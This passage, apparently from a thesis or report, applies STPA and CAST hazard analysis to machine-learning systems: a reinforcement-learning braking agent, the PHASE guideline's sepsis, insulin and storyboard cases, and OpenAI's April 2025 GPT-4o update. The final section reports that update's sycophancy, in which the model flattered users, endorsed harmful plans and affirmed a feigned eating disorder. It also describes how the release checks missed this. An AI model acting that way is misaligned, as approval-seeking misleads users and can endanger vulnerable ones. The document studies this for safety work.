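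For each situation, the network produces four numbers, one per action, which estimate the total reward that will follow. The car takes the action with the highest number. Training reduces the square of this error:

$$\text{error} = \big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s', b)\,\big] - Q(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action taken, *r* the reward that follows, *s′* the next situation, and *Q* the network's estimate. The maximum is over the four actions *b* available to the car next. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the "old" estimate comes from a slightly older copy of the network. The training targets come from the reward and the network's own earlier estimates rather than from human labels, so a flaw in the reward function causes the kind of damage that a flawed label caused in the hospital.

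Chae and colleagues wanted the car to avoid collisions and also to get out of the risky situation quickly. A car that stopped for everyone on the pavement would be safe and useless. Their reward function is

$$r_t = -(\alpha d_t^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v_t \;-\; (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δ*v* is the speed lost in that time step and *v* is the car's speed. The first term punishes braking, and punishes it more when the pedestrian is far away. The second applies only in a collision, which the simulator records if the car comes within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian. The weights are α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100.

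### Stages, arrows and data

DeepSTPA's diagram covers reward design, training settings, evaluation and deployment. Filling in those stages from what Chae and colleagues report gives the table below.

| Stage | What the developers decided | What came back to them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | The two penalties and their four weights | The car stopped about 5 metres from the pedestrian in most trials |
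| Training settings | Cars at 10 to 60 km/h, pedestrians at 2 to 4 metres per second; a separate store of collisions for the agent to relearn from | Total reward per episode, which settled after about 2,000 episodes |
| Evaluation | 10,000 simulated trials at each of 16 warning times, plus the pedestrian test of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars | Collision rates, and scores in the Euro NCAP test |
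| Deployment | Nothing, since the agent drove only in a simulator | Nothing |

Even before any hazard analysis, the layout shows that training used pedestrians moving at 7 to 14 km/h, a jogging or running pace. The agent avoided every collision in the Euro NCAP test with a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, but that pedestrian appears four seconds before a possible collision. The reported training and tests include no pedestrian who steps out late and then walks. It is unknown whether this matters, but an agent trained only on runners might learn that people clear the road quickly.

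In DeepSTPA's diagrams, the solid lines that stand for control carry data as well as commands, whereas a downward arrow usually represents authority. For the braking agent, these lines carry three different kinds of things. The engineers impose the reward function on the agent. The pedestrian's position is feedback, and Chae and colleagues call it that. The agent's own driving in the simulator produced the stored experiences that it relearns from.

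The collision store shows why an investigator should trace a data line back to the people responsible for it. Collisions became rare during training, so the agent seldom relearned from one, and its behaviour kept fluctuating. Chae and colleagues therefore added a "trauma memory" that holds only collisions, and each training batch then combined 32 ordinary experiences with 10 collisions. Training stabilised only with this memory. The engineers who decided what went into it are responsible for its contents and can explain their choices to an investigator. Leaving it out could be written as an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type: the engineers do not supply extra collision examples when collisions are rare in training. Unusually for a training decision, an experiment tested the effect of this omission, but it measured reward and its stability, not how many pedestrians were hit by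 the agent trained without the memory.

### The incomplete reward, written out

Qi and colleagues give five example unsafe control actions for the braking system, including an incomplete reward function and a convolution kernel that is too large. The reward example is the stronger of these two, but it lacks a context and a hazard, and every reward function is incomplete in some way.

The braking agent offers a way to complete it. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty grow with speed because an agent with a fixed penalty would have no reason to slow down once a collision had become unavoidable. They argue this from the formula and report no run without the speed term. A version of the unsafe control action that follows the five-part form would be:

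> The system designer provides a reward function that penalizes collisions equally at every speed when the car will meet pedestrians who step out too late for it to stop, so the car approaches a pedestrian faster than it would under full braking.

The agent needs its own statement: it does not provide full braking when a pedestrian has stepped out too late. The hazard is the same, and the designer's action is a cause of the agent's action.

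Adding the missing term may not be enough, and the published weights show why. With speeds in metres per second, the penalty for a collision is about 100.1 at 10 km/h and 102.8 at 60 km/h. Speed therefore changes it by less than 3 per cent. Suppose a collision is certain and the car will strike at speed *u*. Taking one more metre per second off that speed saves about 0.02*u* in penalty and costs 0.1 + 0.001*d*² in braking, if the discount factor is ignored. Further braking is rewarded only when

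$$u > 5 + \frac{d^2}{20}$$

When a car is going to hit someone at 36 km/h, extra braking increases the reward only within the last 10 metres. When the impact speed will be under 18 km/h, slowing further does not increase the reward. The designers included the right term, but its weight makes it a weak incentive in the cases it was meant for.

The agent nevertheless seems to have braked hard in those cases. Chae and colleagues report that the car had applied full braking in the trajectories that ended in collisions. The agent may not detect early enough that a collision is certain, so the large fixed penalty still gives it a strong incentive to brake. The weak incentive is still worth listing in an STPA analysis, but a CAST investigator would need evidence from the particular car, and the evidence available here suggests that the incentive did not weaken its braking.

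### Is a kernel size a control action?

Image-processing networks often use convolution, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the picture and computes one number at each position. A larger kernel combines information from a wider patch. One that is too large for the task can plausibly blur small details, such as a distant pedestrian, although a lot depends on the rest of the network.

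The first problem is that the braking agent has no kernel. Its network is fully connected, with 15 inputs, five hidden layers and four outputs, and it receives the pedestrian's position as numbers, which the simulation supplies with a little noise added. Qi and colleagues' example would make sense for a camera system that finds the pedestrian and passes the position on, but that would be a different component with its own controller and feedback.

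A more general problem is that a kernel issues no commands. Its size is a fixed property of the network once training is over. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* says that every unsafe control action needs a context, because engineers would leave an action out of the design if it were always unsafe. "The kernel is too large" gives no context. The claim is also circular if the only evidence that the kernel was too large is that the network missed somebody.

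The handbook has a close precedent for design values like this one. Many industrial controllers use three tuned numbers to set how strongly they respond to an error. The handbook treats those numbers as beliefs about how the controlled process behaves, and counts bad tuning as a flaw in the process model. By analogy, a badly chosen kernel size is a causal factor within the learned controller that explains an unsafe control action, not an unsafe control action itself.

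Choosing the kernel size is a decision, though, so the person who chooses it could be a controller of the development process. The statement would then be that the engineer sets a kernel wider than a distant pedestrian's image when the car must detect pedestrians at that distance, which includes a source, an action and a context. "Too large" also fits the handbook's existing subdivision for commands with an excessive value. I still expect this statement to help an investigator less than the reward example, because engineers usually try several kernel sizes and keep the one that tests best. If the tests contain no distant pedestrians, the fault that explains the accident is in the tests.

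### Wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed

Qi and colleagues also add four subtypes of unsafe control action: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. These may only refine the handbook's existing subdivisions. The braking agent can be used to test whether an analyst can apply the subtypes, taking their names in the ordinary sense.

- **Wrong.** Chae and colleagues define the braking term as the "difference" between the speeds at two successive steps. An engineer who subtracts the earlier speed from the later one gets a negative number during braking. The term then changes sign, and the agent earns a reward for braking early.
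- **Invalid.** The four weights have to be positive. A negative λ would be a value that the design does not permit.
- **Incomplete.** The collision penalty lacks a speed term, or the training runs lack walking pedestrians.
- **Perturbed.** Noise disturbs the pedestrian's position.

The words work well as prompts. Asking how this particular formula could be wrong uncovered the sign error, and a general question about flaws in the algorithm might not have.

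The subtypes work less well as categories, because some of them overlap. A reward function without a speed term is incomplete, but one could equally call it wrong. A negative λ is both invalid and wrong. "Perturbed" is the oddest subtype, since Chae and colleagues deliberately added noise to the position to make the system practical. The same disturbance can be a precaution in training and a hazard on the road. The subtype describes only the content supplied, and whether that content is unsafe depends on the context.

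### The comparison with ordinary STPA, and a later method

The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on STPA is thin. Qi and colleagues compare their own method with STPA in a qualitative table, using only the braking example, and rate DeepSTPA as costlier. Some of their criteria come from Zio (2022), *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, which assessed the four methods on emergency braking using a theory of technology acceptance, a framework for judging whether people will take up a tool. A method that is easy to adopt can still miss important hazards.

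A stronger test would give the same system to separate teams, some using STPA and some using DeepSTPA, and compare their lists with faults planted in the reward function or the training settings. It would also need to record the hours each team spent, since a team with a longer checklist and more time will probably find more with any method.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to the same kind of system, treating the trained agent as a black box and looking for hazards by experiment. (STPA-RL, a similarly named method from 2024, uses reinforcement learning to help with ordinary STPA.) *RL-STPA* reviews earlier work on safe training methods, formal verification and runtime monitors, but does not discuss DeepSTPA.

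Their example is a drone that delivers a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and set the package down within half a metre of the target. The agent trains on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. The analysts then divide the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and test each phase separately, adding increasing amounts of sensor noise, delay, wind and blocked vision to see where the agent's behaviour becomes unsafe. If landing proves sensitive to wind, they might train with more wind or add a penalty for touching down too fast, and then test again.

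RL-STPA therefore treats development mainly as the stage where problems are fixed. It replaces the usual control structure with a division of the mission, so its diagram has no box for the person who wrote the reward function. This is a serious omission for CAST, where the investigator has to explain that person's decision. However, Senczyszyn and colleagues do have a procedure for finding out what the agent does, and DeepSTPA needs one to go with its list of possible faults.

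### Backwards from a collision

Suppose a car with the braking agent is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out at walking pace 1.5 seconds ahead, and the car hits her. The car was about 21 metres away and could have stopped in about 10 metres at the agent's strongest braking, so the collision was avoidable. The agent's unsafe control action was not providing strong braking when a pedestrian was crossing far enough ahead for the car to stop.

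The investigator should first rule out causes that have nothing to do with training. If the car's log holds the last five positions and speeds, the investigator can run them through the same network again to see which action it selects. If it selects strong braking, the brakes or the connection to them are suspect. If it selects strong braking only when given the pedestrian's true positions, the sensors are suspect. If the network had accurate positions and still chose to brake weakly or not at all, the investigator should focus mainly on development.

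At that point, an experiment like RL-STPA's becomes useful. The investigator can repeat the encounter in the simulator and change only the pedestrian's speed. If the collisions begin below 2 metres per second, the lower end of the training range, the missing walkers are a good candidate for the cause. The investigator can then retrain the agent with walkers included and everything else unchanged, much as Obermeyer's team changed only the label. Because training involves chance, the comparison needs several runs with the old settings and several with the new.

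An analyst can then use DeepSTPA's stages to find the people involved. Someone chose a range of 2 to 4 metres per second, and someone accepted the test results. Their beliefs may have been quite reasonable. The agent had no collisions in 130,000 simulated trials with a warning of 1.5 seconds or more, which would support a collision rate below about 1 in 43,000, provided that real pedestrians behaved like the simulated ones. The agent had also passed a Euro NCAP procedure that included a walking pedestrian, which would have reassured anyone who worried about slow walkers. This favourable feedback came from tests that never included a slow pedestrian stepping out late.

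The failures that the developers did see could also have misled them. The collision rate was 61.29 per cent with 0.9 seconds of warning, 18.85 per cent with 1.1 and 0.74 per cent with 1.3. Chae and colleagues attribute these collisions to physics, and for the fastest cars they must be right. With 0.9 seconds of warning, a car at 60 km/h needs 14 metres to stop and has only 12 before the 3-metre line. But training also used no warnings shorter than 1.5 seconds. The shortest warning that gives the brakes enough time is nearly the same as the shortest warning used in training, so a developer could easily blame the brakes for a failure caused partly by the training data.

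An investigator would have little reason to examine the network's individual layers before this. Nobody assigned a job to the third hidden layer of the braking network, so there is no responsibility to compare its behaviour with. A design value of that layer becomes a credible cause if someone changes only that value, retrains the network, and finds that the collision no longer happens. All of these experiments depend on what the developer kept. An investigator can replay the collision with the final network alone, but retraining also requires the simulator, the reward weights and the training settings as they were at the time.

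## PHASE: data and model teams as controllers in three AI systems

DeepSTPA added stages, layers and new subtypes to STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) instead began with the STPA handbook's four steps, applied them to three AI systems and adapted the method where it fitted badly. The resulting guideline is PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its diagrams have boxes for the people who collect data, filter it and train models on it, but none for the layers of a network. Like DeepSTPA, PHASE is used to identify possible accidents before they happen.

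### Three systems, nine diagrams

The first system predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in very premature infants. A hospital in the Netherlands was developing it and running it in shadow mode, in which the model makes predictions but doctors do not act on them. The second is an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Researchers in Canada were developing a reinforcement-learning agent to set each person's doses without human approval. The third covers text-to-image models in general, as filmmakers use them to sketch storyboards.

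Rismani, who led the analyses, had very different amounts of information about the three systems. For sepsis, she spoke with two people who had worked on the model and otherwise relied on a published paper. For insulin, she met regularly for more than half a year with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom developed dosing algorithms. For storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, involving model developers and artists who use the models.

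She drew three diagrams for each system, one for each part of its development or use where somebody had some control.

| System | Diagram | Controllers | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | 9 |
| Sepsis | Model development and evaluation | Data scientist or model team | 12 |
| Sepsis | Clinical use | Physician, warning system | 12 |
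| Insulin | Automatic delivery | Learning agent, pump, glucose monitor | 17 |
| Insulin | Design of the agent | Developer | No count given |
| Insulin | Patient care | Physician, caregiver, artificial pancreas | No count given |
| Storyboards | Data processing | Responsible-AI team, product team, automatic data filter | 22 |
| Storyboards | Integration into a product | The same two teams, the image model, filters for prompts and pictures | 16 |
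| Storyboards | Use by a filmmaker | Client, filmmaker, viewer, the tool, the finished video | 9 |

Five of the nine diagrams cover work done before anyone uses the system, which most of the analyses in the DeepSTPA survey left out.

The clinical-use diagram for sepsis has two versions. If physicians may ignore the warning system, its alarm is feedback and the physician is at the top. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm becomes a control action and the system moves above the physician. The software is the same in both versions, so an investigator has to find out which rule applied on the day of the accident and whether the staff followed that rule.

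### The sepsis dataset as a controlled process

The first sepsis diagram treats the creation of a training dataset as a system with its own hazards. The losses are the same as for the whole project: an infant's life or health, time, reputation, privacy and quality. Rismani and colleagues then list five hazardous states of the dataset. It may break privacy rules, have unbalanced categories, contain wrong labels, be too small, or contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. (A feature is one of the measurements that a model receives as input.)

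The second step identifies three human controllers and the dataset they control. Two of the four control actions are between the data collection team and the hospital's database manager, and the other two are between the data processing team and the collected data. The collection and processing teams were the same people. Treating them as separate controllers is still useful because the two jobs carry different responsibilities, but an investigator should not blame poor communication between two teams with the same members.

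The nine unsafe control actions are mistakes in selecting and preparing records. The team might use the wrong criteria for including infants, choose unsuitable clinical variables, put an infant in the wrong group (sepsis or no sepsis), or balance the groups badly.

Rismani and colleagues offer four broad explanations for the last step: the team did not ask physicians what data it needed, nobody inspected the data properly (for example, by looking at simple summary statistics), the hospital's anonymisation was inadequate, or the processing fell below normal standards.

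Every item here fits the existing vocabulary, without attributing beliefs or decisions to the dataset. The sepsis diagram includes a database manager, whom an investigator could interview, whereas Walsh and Schulker left out whoever supplied the claims.

### A feature that contains the doctor's suspicion

The hazard about suspicion is the most instructive of the five because accurate, correctly labelled data can still ruin the model.

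Late-onset sepsis is hard to recognise because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions in newborns. By the time a blood culture is positive, the disease has progressed a long way, so doctors often start antibiotics when they only suspect it. The model is meant to raise an alarm before that suspicion arises.

Suppose the training records include whether each infant was receiving antibiotics. Most infants with sepsis would have been, because their doctors suspected it, so the model would learn that antibiotics predict sepsis. For an infant nobody is worried about, the lack of antibiotics would lower the score. The alarm might come only after a doctor has prescribed the drug, too late to be useful. The system could also do harm before then, because a physician who trusts it may take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the infant is well.

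Testing can easily miss this. If the team tests the model on other records from the same hospital, those records contain the same clue and the model scores well. The cost-based tests of the patient-selection algorithm had a similar limitation.

A full unsafe control action would be something like this:

> The data processing team selects a clinical variable as a feature when it changes only after a clinician suspects sepsis, so the training dataset includes information about which patients clinicians suspected of having sepsis.

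Antibiotic use could be a good feature for a model that predicts how long an infant will stay in hospital, so the variable is not unsafe in itself.

For CAST, the statement stops too early, because its hazard is a property of a dataset and an investigation starts from an event such as an infant being treated too late. The third diagram includes that hazard, as a physician diagnosing sepsis late. The investigator has to work back from there to the warning system that gave no alert, then to the evaluation that did not detect the problem, and finally to the choice of feature. Rismani and colleagues intend PHASE to support this kind of tracing. In their example, an investigator could locate the fault in the data, the model, the clinician's understanding, or a combination of them.

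An investigator can also test the choice of feature. The hospital's records should show when each doctor first acted on a suspicion, so the investigator can compare the model's scores before and after that time. Retraining without the suspect variable would then show how much the model relied on it.

However, the diagram oddly leaves out the clinicians, whose suspicions are the source of the problem and whose advice is the first thing the team might have failed to seek. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge the omission. The clinicians appear in the second diagram as collaborators of the model team, but by then the team has already built the dataset.

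### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Across the three systems, Rismani and colleagues found three main kinds of unsafe control action.

- **Malfunction.** The insulin pump does not release the required dose, or the sepsis system raises a false alarm.
- **Poor design decisions or misuse.** The data processing team selects the wrong clinical variables, or developers set a filter's threshold so that harmful pictures get through.
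- **Failures of coordination.** Model developers receive incomplete safety requirements, or receive them too late to act on before a release.

These three prompts are useful, particularly the third, which someone who thinks only about the model would probably miss. They mostly describe where the trouble came from, so they do not replace the handbook's four types, which describe how an action is unsafe. For example, a false sepsis alarm counts as a malfunction, but its cause may be a badly chosen feature, which counts as a poor design decision. An investigator who files the alarm under "malfunction" could easily stop looking for the person who chose the feature.

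The coordination cases fit the older form well. In the storyboard analysis, the responsible-AI team sets requirements for filtering the training data. This control action comes too late if the product team has already processed the data. Several of the 22 unsafe control actions in that diagram involve requirements that came late or not at all. Their causes include a review team with too many requests and a product team that did not explain what the tool was for.

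The order of steps matters inside data processing too. The PHASE guideline's running example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A filter removes unusual individuals from its training data, and one of the unsafe control actions is running the filter before anyone has dealt with missing values. The filter might then remove a person as an outlier because of a gap in their record. The "context" column for this example gives only the setting, criminal justice, and not a condition that makes the filter unsafe, which suggests that the context is hard to state even in the guideline's own example.

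### The team that builds the dataset and the team that uses it

Missing feedback between teams responsible for different parts of development was a cause in all three systems. Often a model team trains on a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, and has no connection to the people who made it.

The storyboard case shows how this could do damage. A filter can remove too much, leaving few pictures of some groups of people, or too little, letting harmful material in. The analysis also includes a warning about filters designed around English. The results become visible only later, when the trained model draws some subjects badly, and the people who see the bad pictures are not the people who set the filter. Without feedback from those people, the filter's designers can go on believing that it works, and the next team may reuse the same threshold.

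Rismani and colleagues also found no feedback between the data scientists and the responsible-AI analyst who sets requirements for the dataset. They suggest that this points to weak quality control and that someone may need to approve the data.

This is not unique to machine learning, as the unchecked load tape in the Milstar case showed. But a dataset can outlast the group that made it, and feedback to that group then corrects nothing. In that case the useful controller is the model team, which chose to train on the dataset. As feedback, it needed a description of how the data were collected, what the filters removed, and for what purpose.

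The way PHASE draws a dataset may hide this. In the first sepsis diagram, the dataset is a controlled process that receives commands. In the second, it is an input to the choice of model. PHASE draws inputs as horizontal arrows, which carry no control and need no feedback, so an analyst who looks only at the second diagram has no reason to ask whether the data were good. An investigator should therefore compare the two diagrams and ask who accepted the dataset before it became an input.

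### What developers do not control

The people Rismani interviewed and worked with could choose data sources, features, labels, model types and performance measures. But they consistently reported that they had little ability to see or control the internal representations a model learns. PHASE therefore puts its boundaries around the processes of development and use, not around the model itself.

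This limit doesn't prevent control in Leveson's sense. A thermostat can keep a room warm without controlling individual air molecules, because it can affect and measure the temperature. Developers similarly need to affect and measure the behaviour that matters. If they can change the training data and test for missed cases of sepsis, they have a working control loop even if they can't explain the model's inner workings. The loop is broken if their tests contain the doctors' suspicions, and a better view of the inner workings is only one way to discover this.

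The limit also varies a lot between the three systems. The sepsis model is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so someone who looked at the weights might well notice a large one on antibiotics. An image model has no such list of weights for individual features. For image tools, Rismani and colleagues drew the boundaries around earlier decisions about data and later decisions about prompts, filters and publication, where people kept some control.

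PHASE also claims that an analyst can record changes in a model's internal representations as changes in its process model, but that is hard to do if nobody can see them. An analyst can instead record a change in the model's behaviour, and then look for the retraining or update that preceded it.

### How far the evidence goes

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA's concepts and steps apply to AI systems, with targeted adaptations. They widen the list of losses to include ones such as privacy and diversity, draw boundaries around processes, let a component's role change with its context, and add causes arising from a system's changing capabilities.

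The first part of the conclusion is well supported because it is modest. Three quite different systems are enough to show that an analyst can describe AI development with controllers, control actions and feedback. The concepts fit partly because they are very flexible. One insulin diagram treats the glucose monitor as a controller whose control action is to monitor glucose, although in the handbook's terms a sensor supplies feedback. This slip is probably harmless, since "the monitor reports a wrong value" appears among the scenarios either way. The filmmaker's diagram even treats a finished video as a controller, because it sends a message to the viewer. With concepts this flexible, the fit is not very surprising, and it is little evidence that the analysis finds the hazards that matter.

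The evidence for that is much weaker:

- Rismani led all three analyses and wrote the guideline from them. Her co-authors reviewed the results, and she checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but no second analyst worked through the same system independently. Rismani and colleagues themselves recommend using several analysts and comparing their lists.
- The pilot was with students on a graduate course, and the guideline also went to workshops. This helped to improve its wording, which is different from testing whether its users find more hazards.
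- The analyses did not explain any accident. The sepsis model was in shadow mode and the insulin agent was still in research.
- What an analysis finds depends on its first step. The diagram for automatic insulin delivery produced no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks. Its only two hazards were a dose that is too large and one that is too small, so this is hardly surprising.

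The claim that changing capabilities are a cause "unique to AI" is also too strong. Leveson's list already covers retraining and expanded use, and the Ariane 5 and pacemaker cases are examples of expanded use. Both kinds of change are important, though, and probably happen more often with learned components. PHASE is still useful as a reminder to ask about updates.

Each storyboard diagram took Rismani a fairly modest 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews. But *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that practitioners seldom anticipate hazards in this way. Most CAST investigators will therefore have to draw the development side of the diagram themselves.

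### A language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation

A second STPA, of a system that a company had already built for its own use, shows some of what such an analysis recommends about data. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) examines software that analyses weekly reports from Aerospace Corporation managers who deal with customers. One model, further trained on labelled reports, picks out negative paragraphs as possible risks. Another compares these paragraphs across customers and flags those that are at least 65 per cent similar for a person to review. The system is meant to catch problems that affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch bases.

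Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control loops and proposed more than 100 mitigations. These numbers are less impressive than they look because 39 of the scenarios came from postulating three for every loop. The two mitigations they list as specific to AI are "selecting appropriate training data" and monitoring the model's input data. The first is of little use because it does not specify what would make the data inappropriate or who should decide. A separate item, reviewing test data against the system's requirements, is more useful because it provides a standard for judging the data.

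In one of the loops, the developer tunes the model to meet a required false-positive rate (the share of harmless paragraphs that the model wrongly flags) and receives training results as feedback. Meeting that requirement does not ensure safety on its own, because a model that flags nothing would meet it. Crombie and Byrne have a separate requirement for detecting real risks, and a developer needs to meet both at once.

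Their most useful loop for training data controls the people who write the reports. The first hazard on their list is that managers do not write down bad news. The chief engineer's office is responsible for telling them to, and its feedback is the number and source of negative items. Choosing better training examples cannot make up for reports that omit the problems. The sepsis diagram has no such loop because it begins at the hospital database, not with the clinicians who enter the data. The developers should also watch for a side effect of the remedy, because if managers start to report more problems, or describe them differently, the new reports will no longer resemble those the model was trained on.

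## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a missing evaluation as a control problem

DeepSTPA and PHASE help analysts list faults that might occur during model development. Such a fault occurred at OpenAI in April 2025, and the company publicly explained how it happened. An update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and agree with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Staff had checked the update in several ways before releasing it, but none of those checks measured flattery.

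Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of its raters instead of giving better answers.

Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* from 29 April and the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) from 2 May. The software developer Willison (2025) found the April post "relatively thin" but compared the May post to a good postmortem of a service outage. Neither post names anyone who made a decision, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how both came across. The CAST analysis here is an illustration based on these posts, not an investigation with interviews and internal records.

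### Four days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. To reduce the damage quickly, they changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

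OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Nobody was harmed in that exchange, but someone who really had the illness could have received the same reply.

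The cause lay in the last part of training. In that part, OpenAI first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with reward signals such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was.

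In the April post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the May post, it said each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A little arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose that the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and that the total reward is a weighted sum of the signals. Training favours the flattering answer when

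$$\sum_{k} w_k\,\Delta_k \;>\; w_p\,\Delta_p$$

On the right, *w* with the index *p* is the weight of the primary signal and Δ is the honest answer's lead on that signal. The left side is the sum of the flattering answer's leads on the other signals, each multiplied by its weight. If the right side is 10, a new signal that contributes 6 or a different change that contributes 5 leaves the honest answer ahead on its own, but with both the flattering answer wins by 11 to 10. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights, and changes to memory or data may affect the model other than through the reward. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

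### What the checks showed before release

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. The table gives the results from the May post.

| Check | Result | Why it did not reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test: a small number of users try the new model | These users seemed to like it | It recorded ratings, preferences and usage |
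| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No problem reported | The ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed | Research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process |

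The A/B test was the weakest protection, although it involved real users, because it measured users' approval and the update had trained the model partly on that approval. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattery would do well on the test. The patient-selection algorithm had the same weakness, since cost was both its proxy label and the measure the industry used for testing.

The remaining warning sign was some testers' subjective doubts. OpenAI says it had to choose between releasing an update with good test results and withholding it because of those doubts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

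The decision to release the April update despite testers' remarks may have looked more reasonable then than it does now. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and an investigator would want to see what testers had written about earlier versions. Managers could have learned very little from the April remarks if some tester had found every update slightly off, but ignoring them is much harder to explain if such remarks were unusual.

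### The loss and the controllers

In CAST's first step, the loss is harm to a user's health, relationships or finances after ChatGPT encouraged a harmful belief or plan. The hazard is that ChatGPT endorses such beliefs and plans to please the user. The constraint is that OpenAI must not release a model that does this. The posts provide good evidence of the hazard but very little of the loss, and neither documents a case of harm to a user. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, and with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, even a rare kind of harm could affect many of them.

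A full CAST analysis would also cover the design of the app, the regulators and whatever support users had. The posts imply three controllers for the training and release decisions, although OpenAI may divide the work differently.

- **The training team** chooses the reward signals and their weights. It had evidence that each change was an improvement, but it combined them without a measure of their joint effect on flattery.
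- **The evaluation staff** choose the tests and try out the model by hand. People at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet no release test followed from those discussions.
- **The release managers** approve an update or withhold it. They expected a fairly subtle change, and their feedback was contradictory.

The fourth step of CAST looks for flaws in the control structure as a whole. The clearest one here is that OpenAI's checks on behaviour were less formal than its checks on the safety risks it already tracked. It had tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but staff used them more to follow overall progress than to block a release.

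Use of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that far more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Flattery that wastes some time when a user asks for code could be dangerous when the user asks about stopping medication. This is a clear case of asynchronous evolution, because people's use of the product changed and OpenAI's focus did not keep up.

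### Three findings behind "nobody tested for flattery"

An investigator who writes "there was no sycophancy evaluation" has not yet said what failed, because "evaluation" can mean three things. It can mean the order to run a test, which is a control action in STAMP; the resulting score, which is feedback; or the conclusion someone draws from the score, which becomes part of a process model.

As missing feedback, it reads:

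When the release managers approved the April update, they had received no measure of how often the model endorsed users' harmful beliefs and plans, so they did not know the new version was worse than the old one.

Building a sycophancy test and sending its score to the managers probably would not have been a sufficient remedy under the rules of April 2025. The score would presumably have been treated like those for deception and hallucination, which seldom stopped a release. The managers would have weighed a bad score against evidence that users were content, much as they had weighed the testers' doubts. A score might have persuaded them where those doubts did not, but the process did not require them to act on it.

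The same sentence can also describe a control action that nobody provided:

The release managers do not order a sycophancy evaluation when an update adds a reward signal based on user approval, so ChatGPT endorses users' harmful beliefs and plans.

Here the remedy is a duty. Someone must order the test whenever the reward signals change in this way, and someone must have the authority to stop the release if the result is bad. The stopping needs its own statement, because a company can order a test and ignore it:

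> The release managers approve the update when the model endorses users' harmful beliefs and plans, so the public receives such replies.

OpenAI describes a decision to launch the update, so the unsafe control action fits better under "provides", as approving the release, than as "did not block the release". The second wording would suit a process in which updates ship unless somebody objects. The difference matters for the remedy, because an optional veto is easy to forget, whereas a required signature shows the investigator who approved the release.

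Under the third reading, the fault is a wrong process model:

The release managers believed the update was good for users because it did well in offline evaluations and an A/B test, neither of which measured flattery.

OpenAI wrote that it thought it had all the right ingredients in place, which is some evidence for this. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that staff believed the existing tests covered flattery in particular. They had talked about the risk before, so at least some of them may have known that no test for it existed.

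The remedy for a wrong belief differs from both of the others. Adding a sycophancy test leaves in place the belief that "our tests cover what matters", so the next unexpected behaviour will get through in the same way. Evaluation staff could instead give the managers a list of the behaviours that no test covers with every update. Managers could also treat unexplained doubts among testers as a sign that the list is incomplete.

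The three findings are compatible. The failure was that nobody ordered a sycophancy test. A false belief about what the existing tests covered may explain why, and poor information about that coverage may explain the belief. Interviews could change this explanation. If a researcher had asked for a sycophancy test and a manager had refused because of the schedule, the manager's belief about coverage would explain little, and the investigator should look at deadlines and competition instead. If nobody had thought of the test, better scores would not have helped, because there was no sycophancy score to improve.

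### What OpenAI changed

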